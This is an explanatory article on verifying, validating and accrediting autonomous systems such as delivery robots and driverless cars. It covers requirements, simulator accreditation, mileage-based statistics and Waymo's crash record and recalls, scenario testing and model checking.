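# Verification, validation and accreditation of autonomous systems and their cooperation

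## What do verification, validation and accreditation mean for an autonomous system?

Engineers and public authorities use verification, validation and accreditation to decide how far they can rely on a machine or a computer model of one. Verification is the check that a system or model meets its stated requirements. Validation is the check that it is fit for its intended use in the real world. Accreditation is an official decision that a model or simulation, with its data, is acceptable for a stated purpose. Makers of software, medicines and medical devices routinely verify and validate their products. Accreditation in this sense comes from the US armed forces, which use simulation to design equipment, train crews and plan operations.

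An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions towards a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that are not fully predictable. Examples include driverless cars, drones and underwater vehicles. These systems are hard to check because they must work in situations that nobody can list beforehand. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe assurance, the gathering of evidence that such machines deserve trust, as an unresolved problem. They write that much current practice still mirrors the methods used for conventional computer-controlled machinery. Their report grew out of a 2024 workshop of thirty researchers and practitioners.

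IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has a draft guide to the verification of autonomous systems, P2817. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that the guide was nearing completion after six years. It is meant to help each user put together a process that suits their own needs and resources, so it will not prescribe a single procedure.

### Autonomy and automation

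Autonomy has no settled definition. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, a consensus paper from an IEEE working group, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) identify three features on which there is some agreement: independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, limited human intervention, and a complex and unpredictable environment. A robot in an assembly plant lacks the third. It may be clever and run all day without help, but the plant controls everything it can encounter, so engineers can predict all its behaviour, including its decisions. Leahy and colleagues therefore call it automated rather than autonomous.

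On this view, much of the difference between automation and autonomy comes from the system's environment. The same navigation software could count as automation in a sealed warehouse and as autonomy on a public pavement.

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British defence laboratory Dstl, instead defines a system as autonomous if it uses artificial intelligence to determine its own course of action. Leahy and colleagues do not require intelligence, since quite simple machines can behave in complicated ways once they interact with their surroundings. Their definition is more useful here because a robot that follows hand-written rules can surprise its makers on a busy street just as one that learned from data can. Both accounts recognise the problem, stated plainly by Dstl, that people value these systems for their ability to respond to the unexpected,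 but this ability also makes it difficult to be confident in them.

### A delivery robot and a doorway

Take a wheeled robot that carries meals along city pavements and must never block a doorway. That sentence is a requirement, but nobody can check it yet. It leaves open what a doorway is, how much of one the robot has to obstruct before it counts as blocking, and whether two seconds matter. A checkable version, with numbers invented for the example, might read: the robot must not narrow the free passage at any doorway to less than 90 centimetres for a full five seconds. In symbols, let *w*ᵢ(*t*) be the free width that the robot leaves at doorway *i* at time *t*. Then

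for every *i* and every *t* there is a *t*′ between *t* and *t* + 5 s with *w*ᵢ(*t*′) ≥ 0.9 m.

Engineers would next divide this rule into requirements for each part of the robot. The camera software has to recognise doorways, the planner has to choose waiting places clear of them, and the wheels and brakes have to stop the robot where the planner intended. Leahy and colleagues divide a rule about stopping at least ten feet from a pedestrian in the same way, and point out that perception, decision and movement each need a different kind of requirement. It may be feasible to check any one of these requirements, but it is harder to show that together they guarantee the original rule. For example, if the camera misses one doorway in a thousand, even a faultless planner will eventually park the robot in front of a doorway.

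The requirement also needs limits. An operating domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work, such as place, weather, traffic and communications. The car industry calls this the "operational design domain". For the delivery robot, it might be the mapped pavements of one district, at least two metres wide, in daylight, without snow, and within reach of a mobile network. Outside that domain, the developer promises nothing about doorways, but the robot still needs some safe way to behave.

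Within the domain, engineers test against scenarios. A scenario describes a situation and how it unfolds. For example, the robot waits outside a shop and a customer wants to leave. In a concrete scenario, every parameter has a value. The door might be 95 centimetres wide and open outwards, the robot might arrive at 0.8 metres per second, and a woman with a pram might push the door four seconds later.

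To verify the robot, its makers could prove mathematically that a model of the planner never selects a forbidden waiting place. They could also run thousands of simulated deliveries, or put the real robot in front of real doors and measure the gap. These methods all check the robot against the written requirement about 90 centimetres and five seconds, but they will not reveal whether the requirement itself is a poor one.

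A robot could pass every such check and still be a nuisance. A wide wheelchair may need more than 90 centimetres, and five seconds is a long time at the entrance to a casualty ward. The robot may also keep so far from doors that customers have to walk down the street to collect their food. Validation is meant to find such problems. The UK Verification and Validation Network, a research network for autonomous systems, describes it as confirming that the final system behaves as intended "in its target environment". For the delivery robot, that means weeks on real pavements, with someone watching and questioning the people who use the doors.

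The usual slogan is that verification asks whether the system was built right and validation asks whether it was the right system to build. Kannan and Salado (2025), in *A Theory-driven Interpretation and Elaboration of Verification and Validation*, find this intuitive but too loose to reason with. They separate needs, which are outcomes that people want, such as free access to buildings, from requirements, which are functions that a system must perform, such as the rule about 90 centimetres. Verifying the system then means comparing it with the requirements, and validating it means comparing it with the needs. Developers can also validate the requirements before anyone has built a robot, by asking wheelchair users whether a robot that met them all would leave people with free access.

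### Accrediting the simulator

Most of those thousands of deliveries will be simulated, so the results are only as reliable as the simulator. The US military met this problem early. In *An Overview of Model and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, Youngblood and Pace (1995) attribute the growing concern to worries about legal liability and to smaller defence budgets, which forced more reliance on simulation. They also mention the loss of at least one fly-by-wire aircraft (one whose controls work through a computer) that investigators had traced to inadequate modelling and simulation. At the time, there were many definitions of verification, validation and accreditation, and they were "sometimes contradictory". A Pentagon directive of January 1994 led to a common set, which defined accreditation as official certification that a model or simulation was acceptable for a specific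 purpose.

Thirty years later the wording has hardly changed. The current US Department of Defense instruction (DoD, 2024) extends the three checks to the data behind a model and requires accreditation "for a specific intended use". A statement of that use has to cover the class of problem, how people will apply the simulation, and the kind of output they will take from it. For the delivery robot, the problem might be whether it is ready for one district. The application would be ten thousand simulated deliveries with varied doors and pedestrians, and the output would be the share of deliveries that break the five-second rule.

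Verification and validation also apply to the simulator itself. Its developers verify it by showing that the program matches their design. For example, if the design specifies that pedestrians walk at 1.4 metres per second, the simulated pedestrians should walk at that speed. The developers validate the simulator by comparing it with the real world, for example by checking at a sample of real doors whether the real robot stops within a few centimetres of where the simulated one stopped. An accreditation authority, the organisation or person responsible for approving the simulator's use, then weighs this evidence against criteria for that use and approves or refuses it. In a civilian setting, the authority would be whoever relies on the results, perhaps the operator's safety board or a city office.

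Fidelity is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of reality that matter for its use. For a robot that finds doors by camera, glare on a glass door matters a good deal, but traffic noise probably does not. The features that matter are not always obvious in advance. Farrell and colleagues describe a project on robotic grasping of space debris in which requirements that appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into the limitations of physical hardware. Because fidelity depends on the use, accreditation does too, so a simulator accredited for dry summer days is not thereby accredited for icy conditions.

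### Other meanings of the same words

The robot needs approval before it can operate on the street. Approval is an authority's decision that the system itself may be used or sold, and it includes certification and the type approval of vehicles. Accrediting the simulator does not guarantee approval and is not always required for it. A city might approve the robot on physical trials alone, or reject it on evidence from a properly accredited simulator.

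Test laboratories have their own kind of accreditation. ILAC, long the international body for laboratory accreditation, describes it as an independent evaluation of organisations that test, inspect and certify, to ensure their competence and impartiality. A successor has held that role since January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. An accredited laboratory may measure gaps at doorways very reliably, but its accreditation implies nothing about the robot or about any simulator the laboratory owns.

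Testing and certification bodies also use "verification" and "validation" differently from systems engineers. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international vocabulary standard, defines both as confirming that something fulfils specified requirements. Notes to the definitions link verification to claims about things that have already happened and validation to claims about an intended future use. Someone from a certification body and a systems engineer could therefore agree that a robot had been validated but mean different things.

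| | Systems engineering | US military simulation | Testing and certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The system matches its specification | The model matches its developer's description and specifications | "Confirmation of truthfulness" |
| Validation | The system meets the user's need | The model represents the real world accurately enough for its intended use | "Confirmation of plausibility" for an intended use |
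| Accreditation | Not a standard term for the system itself | Official acceptance of a model for a stated purpose | Independent evaluation of a laboratory or certifier |

Usage varies even within one column. Youngblood and Pace note that some people said "requirements validation" for what the US Navy called design verification, and Kannan and Salado, writing three decades later, still complain of confusion and misuse. In what follows, verification means checking a system or model against stated requirements, and validation means checking whether it is fit for real use. Accreditation refers only to models and simulations, and the term for the system itself is approval.

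### Uncertainty and context

Leahy and colleagues trace the special difficulty of verifying autonomous systems to two connected sources, uncertainty and context.

They use "uncertainty" mainly to mean a lack of knowledge about the environment. Engineers often verify a system against a model of its surroundings, and they cannot model what they do not know is there. The model matches the surroundings less well when an operator moves the system to a new place, when the place changes, or when the system itself changes the place. Suppose a café on the robot's route starts to serve coffee through a window. The map shows a wall and the camera has learned to recognise doors, so the robot waits in front of the only opening that customers are using. Or suppose regular pedestrians learn that the robot always gives way and start to walk straight at it, forcing it towards the shopfronts more often than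 any test did.

Context covers the legal, ethical and social side of a decision. Developers used to deal with these matters at design time, as qualities of the whole product. When a machine makes its own choices, whether it acts lawfully or considerately depends on what it decides in each situation, so engineers have to turn those qualities into behaviour they can check. Leahy and colleagues give an example from healthcare. A robot may correctly judge that a patient needs some intervention. It then needs a different kind of judgement to choose the best one, explain it to the patient, and decide how far to encourage consent and whether to call in someone else to help.

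The doorway rule has the same weakness. A man in a wheelchair comes along a narrow stretch of pavement, and the robot can make room for him only by moving into the entrance of a shop that has closed for the night. A considerate person would do that, but the "never" in the rule forbids it. The makers can write an exception, but then the robot has to recognise that the shop is closed, and a fire alarm inside would call for another exception.

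Leahy and colleagues offer expert judgement rather than measurements, and their paper covers only verification. Both difficulties also affect validation, because a requirement that overlooks the coffee window or the wheelchair is faulty however well the robot satisfies it. The two difficulties need different remedies. More observation of the street will reduce uncertainty, but even complete knowledge of the street would not settle who ought to give way. People have to decide that before engineers can verify anything.

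### Convoys, mixed teams and swarms

Cooperating systems are autonomous systems that share information or coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. In a convoy, for example, vehicles such as lorries on a motorway follow one another and adjust their speed and spacing together. A mixed team combines members with different abilities, often including people. Farrell and colleagues describe one from the French Army's CoHoMa challenge, in which operators in a vehicle work with robots in the field and have to reach successive lines of territory without being detected. Open questions for this team include how to guarantee that a robot will retrace its path when it loses communication, and that a ground robot and a drone can disable a trap together.

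A swarm is a group of robots whose collective behaviour arises from local interactions and not from a central plan. Each robot might react only to its nearest neighbours. The group can then show emergent behaviour, which nobody can work out from the program of any one robot.

Machines can get in each other's way even when they aren't working as a team. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) describes a cluster of robots from the company Coco that a runner filmed. Coco said an error had made several of them reroute simultaneously as they were leaving their station for the day.

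Nothing in the news story suggests that anyone was harmed, but the doorway rule shows how checking each robot separately could miss such a cluster. If six robots queue outside a restaurant and each stands in front of the door for four seconds before the next takes its place, every robot obeys the five-second rule, but nobody can get out for 24 seconds. The remedy is to limit the total time that all the robots together can block the doorway, a requirement that no test of a single robot can verify.

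## How much can testing show about one autonomous system?

Testing can show only a limited amount, even about a single robot. Developers can put the robot to work and count how often it fails, or stage particular situations and watch what it does. Driverless cars are a good example for comparing the two approaches, because they have driven many miles on public roads and their operators in the United States must report crashes to the federal government.

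### Miles without a failure

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of *r* failures per mile, and no failure makes the next one more or less likely. The number of failures in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare and independent events. The chance of driving *n* miles without a failure is

P(no failures) = e^(−*rn*).

A developer wants to show that the true rate is below *r*. If it were *r* or worse, the chance of *n* clean miles would be at most e^(−*rn*). The developer therefore has to drive far enough to bring this chance down to 1 − *C*, where *C* is the required confidence (0.95 for 95 per cent). Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

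*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*.

Confidence of 95 per cent means that a car with failure rate *r*, the rate the developer wants to rule out, would pass the test only one time in twenty. It does not mean that the car is 95 per cent likely to be safe. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, the required distance is about three times the average distance between failures at rate *r*.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to road deaths. They worked at RAND, an American research institute, and took as their benchmark the US death rate of 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their formula treats each mile as a separate trial, *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *r*), but for such a small *r* the two versions give practically the same answer:

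*n* = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a single death.

If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles instead of 275 million, because the chance of seeing no more than one failure, (1 + *rn*)e^(−*rn*), falls to 5 per cent only when *rn* reaches 4.74. If the death comes just before the end of the original 275 million miles, the developer can claim at that point only that the rate is below about 1.7 per 100 million. It is also not quite legitimate to continue to 435 million miles as though that had always been the plan, because a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark then gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

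All this shows only that a car is no worse than the benchmark. Demonstrating that it is better takes much longer, as these results from Kalra and Paddock show. "Power" is the chance that the test will detect a real improvement.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
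| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the car is 20% better than human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distances in the last row grow so quickly because they depend on the inverse square of the difference between the two rates. For a car only 5 per cent better than human drivers, the distance for deaths is 215 billion miles.

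The derivation also assumes a fixed rate, and therefore a car that does not change. If engineers replace the software after 200 million clean miles, those miles are evidence about the old version, and under a strict reading of the formula the count restarts at zero. A fleet driving an assumed five million miles a week would need 55 weeks on the same software to reach 275 million miles, and no responsible developer would leave a known fault in place for that long.

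Resetting the mileage count to zero is too harsh if an update changes only a small part of the software, but someone then has to argue that the new version is no worse, and mileage alone is not enough to support that argument. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, objects more generally that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. Nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions first, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

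An invented example shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a car's death rate is either 0.5 or 2 per 100 million miles. Driving 100 million miles without a death is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely at the lower rate. Someone who began at even odds should now be 82 per cent sure that the car has the lower rate, while someone who began 90 per cent sure should now be 98 per cent sure. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, and that the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence. In practice, much of the case for safety therefore rests on design reviews, proofs and other evidence from before the car went on the road.

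### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost as many as Kalra and Paddock's first figure. They drove in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anybody and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

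Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. That is roughly 180 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. With 180 crashes, chance alone would shift the rate by about 15 per cent either way, far too little to explain the gap.

Uncertainty about the human benchmark matters more than chance variation. Drivers do not report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the injury crash figure for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32 per cent that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

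The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo. It examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of 68 per cent, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions by city as 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Waymo's own injury figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three, at 90 per cent. The institute's rates are for crashes and Waymo's are for crashes with a reported injury, so the ranking of cities can depend on which crashes are counted.

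The 95 per cent reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death is based on only about three crashes, where the benchmark would predict 58. But a fleet with a true average of more than about nine such crashes over that distance would rarely have as few as three. The reduction is therefore large, though its exact size is uncertain.

Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference. Even if nobody had died in any crash involving one of its cars, the formula would put the upper limit after 271.3 million miles at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the benchmark of 1.09. A single death would raise the limit to about 1.75. The benchmark is also wrong for this fleet because it covers every kind of American road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.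 If the death rate for human drivers on those streets were half the benchmark, the required distance would double.

The miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few events for each, and it points out that the fleet's growth gives recent miles more weight. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told *Fortune* that the constant changes make it difficult to draw definitive conclusions (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo uses a safety case, not the crash record, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

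### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars had already driven themselves on freeways for years when the company opened such trips to passengers in California in November 2025. Some of its cars then drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 such entries by the time of the June recall. Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. From 16 June it updated the software to detect construction zones and avoid them, according to a copy of the federal recall record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

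The update did not fix the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

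On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the company as saying that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit near the Route 101 site. By the end of November, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its cars, and its only fix was to keep them off freeways.

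None of this contradicts the 82 per cent. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and an incursion that injures nobody adds nothing to a count of injuries. Yet a repeatable failure could disappear in the average even if the count did include freeways and people did get hurt. The overall rate is a sum over kinds of situation,

*r* = Σ *m*ₛ*f*ₛ,

where *m*ₛ is how often the car meets situation *s* per million miles and *f*ₛ is the chance that a meeting ends in an injury crash.

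As an invented example, suppose a car meets ten closed freeway lanes per million miles, drives into half of them, and injures someone in one of every hundred entries. Closures then add 10 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. This raises Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.72 and reduces its advantage over human drivers from 82 per cent to 81. The car would still look excellent on average, but that average would not show that road workers behind the cones were safe.

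The failures are not independent either, although the Poisson model assumes they are. One driver's distraction does not cause the next driver's, but cars that run the same software are liable to make the same mistake at the same place, as the three near Burlingame seem to have done. Such a fault can go undetected for millions of miles and then appear several times in one night.

Other Waymo recalls also concern particular situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road safety agency, covers cars that stopped for a school bus but could set off again before the bus had switched off its flashing lights or folded away its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* concerns an empty car that met an impassable flood on a 40-mile-an-hour road in April 2026. The second November recall covers cars that did not stay stopped for a police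 officer's hand signals. An engineer can reproduce each of these situations deliberately, which is the reason for testing by scenario.

### From a sentence to a test case

A developer who suspects a problem with closed lanes can test a car on hundreds of them in a week, in simulation or on a private track, without waiting to encounter them in traffic. The developer can rerun the same tests on each new release, so checking a software change takes hours of computing instead of a year of driving.

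Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in ordinary words. For example, a car in the next lane of a motorway cuts in ahead of the automated car, which has to avoid hitting it. This is enough for a discussion with a regulator or a traffic expert, but a computer cannot run it.

The abstract scenario is the same description written in a formal language. Two vehicles, A and B, travel in the same direction in neighbouring lanes. B starts ahead of A, crosses the lane marking, and ends ahead of A in A's lane. Software can check that the description is consistent and search recorded traffic for matching events, but the description still contains no speeds or distances.

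In the logical scenario, each quantity becomes a parameter with a range, and often with a probability distribution taken from real traffic. The concrete scenario fixes each parameter at one value from its range, which a simulator or a test driver can then carry out. The numbers here are again invented.

| Parameter | Range (logical) | One value (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20–35 m/s | 30 m/s |
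| Speed of the other car | 15–35 m/s | 22 m/s |
| Gap as the other car enters the lane | 5–60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–7 s | 3 s |
| The other car's braking afterwards | 0–6 m/s² | 0 |
| Grip of the road (friction coefficient) | 0.3–1.0 | 0.8 |

In this concrete case, the automated car closes on the other at 8 metres per second. If it takes half a second to react, it uses up 4 of the 20 metres and has 16 left in which to lose the difference in speed. The braking it needs is

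*a* = 8² / (2 × 16) = 2 m/s²,

which passengers would hardly notice. Shorten the gap to 8 metres and only 4 are left after the reaction time. The car now needs 8 m/s², slightly more than the 7.8 that a road with this grip allows, and it hits the other car. The functional description fits both cases equally well, so a report that a car "passed the cut-in test" means little until the reader knows the values.

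Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computing time. Six parameters with ten values each give a million concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds per simulation, one computer would need 347 days and a thousand computers about eight hours. That is feasible, but a seventh parameter with ten values, such as the height of the sun, would multiply the time by ten. Cutting in is also only one of many manoeuvres that other drivers make.

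Even the million cases leave many values untested. If the gap is tested at ten evenly spaced values from 5 to 60 metres, those values are about 6 metres apart, at 5, 11.1, 17.2 and so on. All million tests would miss a flaw in the tracking software that caused trouble only at gaps between 12 and 16 metres. Simulations cover only the values someone chose to run, whereas a mathematical proof can sometimes cover a whole range at once.

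### Choosing which cases to run

Engineers can sample scenarios at random instead of using a grid. They draw *N* concrete scenarios *x* from a distribution *p*(*x*) that reflects how often their parameter values occur in real traffic, run them, and use the share that fail as an estimate of the true failure probability. The samples can fall anywhere in the parameter ranges, and the number needed for a given accuracy does not depend on the number of parameters.

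The number of simulations needed depends on how rare failures are. When the probability *P* of failure is small, the relative error of its estimate from *N* simulations is about 1/√(*NP*), so an error of 10 per cent requires around 100 failures. If one cut-in in a million ends in a crash, observing 100 crashes takes around 100 million simulations. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the same arithmetic, since estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires 96 deaths.

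Importance sampling reduces the effort by making dangerous cases more common in the tests than they are on the road and then correcting for it. Engineers draw the scenarios from a different distribution, *q*(*x*), and weight each failure by the ratio of the two:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*),

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the car fails in scenario *xᵢ* and 0 if it does not. If *q* makes some case a thousand times too common, the weight makes it count for a thousandth as much. On average, the estimate is then the same as under ordinary random sampling, provided that *q* gives some chance to every case in which the car could fail.

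Suppose that one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than 10 metres. An engineer runs 1,000 simulations and makes half of them close ones, so that each close case has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of the 500 close cases end in a crash and none of the others do, the estimate is

*P* ≈ (50 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.00001,

or one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. Ordinary random sampling would have taken about five million simulations to produce 50 crashes.

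The saving in test runs depends on knowing which cases are dangerous. The 500 cases with longer gaps each have a weight of about 2, so a single crash among them would have multiplied the estimate by about 200. The absence of crashes in these cases is weak evidence of safety because, by the rule of three, 500 runs without a failure exclude only crash rates above about 0.6 per cent, which is 600 times the estimate of one in 100,000. Importance sampling therefore works well for measuring a known danger but poorly for discovering an unsuspected one. The estimate also depends on *p*. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the engineer believes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate.

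A third approach looks for failures directly instead of estimating their rate. The engineer chooses a score, such as the smallest distance between the two cars during a run. A search program starts from an ordinary cut-in, changes the parameters a little, and keeps the changes that bring the cars closer together. It repeats this until the cars collide or the computing budget runs out. Such a search may find a crash within a few hundred runs where random sampling would need millions.

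The search produces a list of failures with no indication of how often they would occur. Many will be useless because no driver could avoid them, such as a crash caused by a car that cuts in 5 metres ahead at half the speed. Engineers therefore need a standard for what a good driver could have avoided. Waymo compares its system with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the conflict. This is a demanding standard, since real drivers are often neither. If the search finds no failures, this may be because the car is sound or because the search was poor.

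Real accidents are another source of scenarios, and they provide some of the evidence about deaths that the mileage cannot. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in their place in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging, although the company tested its own product, and the cases are ones that people found difficult. Past human crashes also can't include the new kinds of mistake that only a machine would make.

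### Coverage and what the list leaves out

Engineers need a way to tell when they have run enough tests, however they choose the cases. They usually measure coverage, the share of a list of situations that the tests have included. For the cut-in, the list could be all one million combinations of values, or only the pairs of values. Six parameters form 15 pairs, each with 100 pairs of values, which makes 1,500 pairs of values in all. Each test includes 15 of them, and a carefully chosen set of somewhat more than 100 tests can include them all. Such a set catches any fault that two values together will trigger, such as one that occurs whenever the gap is short and the road is wet, but it can miss a fault that also needs low sun.

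For a whole car, the list comes from a model of its operating domain, which might divide the domain by type of road, weather, light and the behaviour of other road users. Coverage is then

number of listed situations tested / number of listed situations.

People write the list, so coverage is measured only against what they thought of. A model could include police cars parked with their lights flashing and police cars that overtake, but not police cars that weave across all the lanes to slow traffic. A developer could then reach 100 per cent coverage without testing a traffic break like the one on Highway 280. Adding the missing entry would lower the coverage figure, even though the developer would know more about the car. Two companies with different lists cannot compare their percentages, which is one argument for agreed sets of scenarios.

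An entry on the list also doesn't guarantee that the tests behind it were good. Waymo knew about construction zones after its June recall, but its cars were still driving into closed lanes in October. "Freeway closure" is a functional scenario with an enormous number of concrete versions. The closure may be marked with cones or barrels, the signs may be upright or blown over, and a works lorry may be entering through a gap that other vehicles are supposed to avoid.

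Recorded driving gives some idea of how much a list leaves out. A method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing counts the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If engineers sort 10,000 recorded events into kinds and 20 of those kinds have a single example, the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000, or 0.2 per cent. A fleet that meets thousands of events a day would then meet several new kinds daily. The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. It also assumes that the roads ahead resemble those in the recordings, an assumption that fails when a company extends its service from city streets to freeways.

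## What can be proved about one autonomous system?

Formal verification proves mathematically that a description of a system meets a requirement in every case the description allows, including cases nobody thought to test. The University of Liverpool's *Verification & Validation* page, from a group that works on such methods, describes the result as "mathematical proof that a system will always meet its (formal) requirements". The proof's value depends on the requirements and on how well the description matches the machine.

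### Searching every state

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a formal model for a violation of a stated property. Suppose the delivery robot has a simple controller. The robot is either driving, waiting for a customer, or halted because it has lost the mobile network. It is also either on clear pavement or at a doorway. That makes six states, and the controller's rules determine which states can follow which.

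| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Driving on clear pavement | Driving on clear pavement, driving at a doorway, waiting on clear pavement, halted on clear pavement |
| Driving at a doorway | Driving on clear pavement, halted at a doorway |
| Waiting on clear pavement | Waiting on clear pavement, driving on clear pavement |
| Waiting at a doorway | Waiting at a doorway, driving at a doorway |
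| Halted on clear pavement | Halted on clear pavement, driving on clear pavement |
| Halted at a doorway | Halted at a doorway, driving at a doorway |

The planner never chooses a doorway as a waiting place, so no transition leads from driving to waiting in one. The network can fail at any moment, and the robot then halts where it is.

To keep the model small, replace the five-second rule with a stricter one: the robot never stands still at a doorway. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, has the symbol □ for "at every moment from now on" and ◇ for "at some moment, now or later". The rule becomes

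□ ¬(at a doorway ∧ (waiting ∨ halted)).

The search starts with the robot driving on clear pavement. The program lists every state that can come next, checks each against the rule, and then does the same for each new state. The first round adds three states, none of which breaks the rule. In the second, the program finds that the robot can go from driving at a doorway to halted at a doorway, which does break it. The program prints the path that led there, called a counterexample, and the engineer can see that the network dropped as the robot was passing a door.

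Suppose the engineer changes how a robot responds to a lost signal, so that at a doorway it drives on to clear pavement before it halts. The program searches again, reaches four states and stops because it finds no more. None of the four breaks the rule. Since the program has followed every transition out of every reachable state, the result holds for runs of any length.

A robot that never left its depot would also obey this rule, so engineers add properties that require progress. One example is □(halted → ◇driving), which means that whenever the robot is halted, it eventually drives again. The controller fails this property, and the counterexample is a loop in which the robot halts and the network never returns. No change to the controller can restore the network, but the property holds if the engineer adds the assumption that the network always returns eventually.

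The computation needed for the search grows quickly, because each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the number of possible states. Twenty variables give about a million states, and 40 give about a trillion. For a group of robots, the numbers of states for each member are multiplied together. Speeds and distances can take infinitely many values, so engineers have to sort them into a few classes before this kind of search can begin.

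### Checking the decisions separately

Many autonomous systems already separate the control system, which steers and brakes, from the program that decides what to do. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) check the decision-making program by itself. They write it as a "rational agent", a program with explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. On their satellites, a layer of software between the two parts turns measurements such as fuel pressure into plain statements such as "a thruster is broken".

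Verifiers can work out which perceptions the agent can receive instead of modelling the physical world in detail. The model checker then supplies every combination of those perceptions. It runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine that can return to each point of choice and try the other option. This is slower than searching a simplified model, but it removes the risk that the model and the program differ.

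The provable property therefore changes from the global □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", to □**B**¬bad, where **B** stands for what the agent believes. The proof shows that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

Such a result matters to anyone who has to judge a machine's conduct. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) compare a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it believes speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. The cars behave identically, but the first needs better information and the second may need a different rule.

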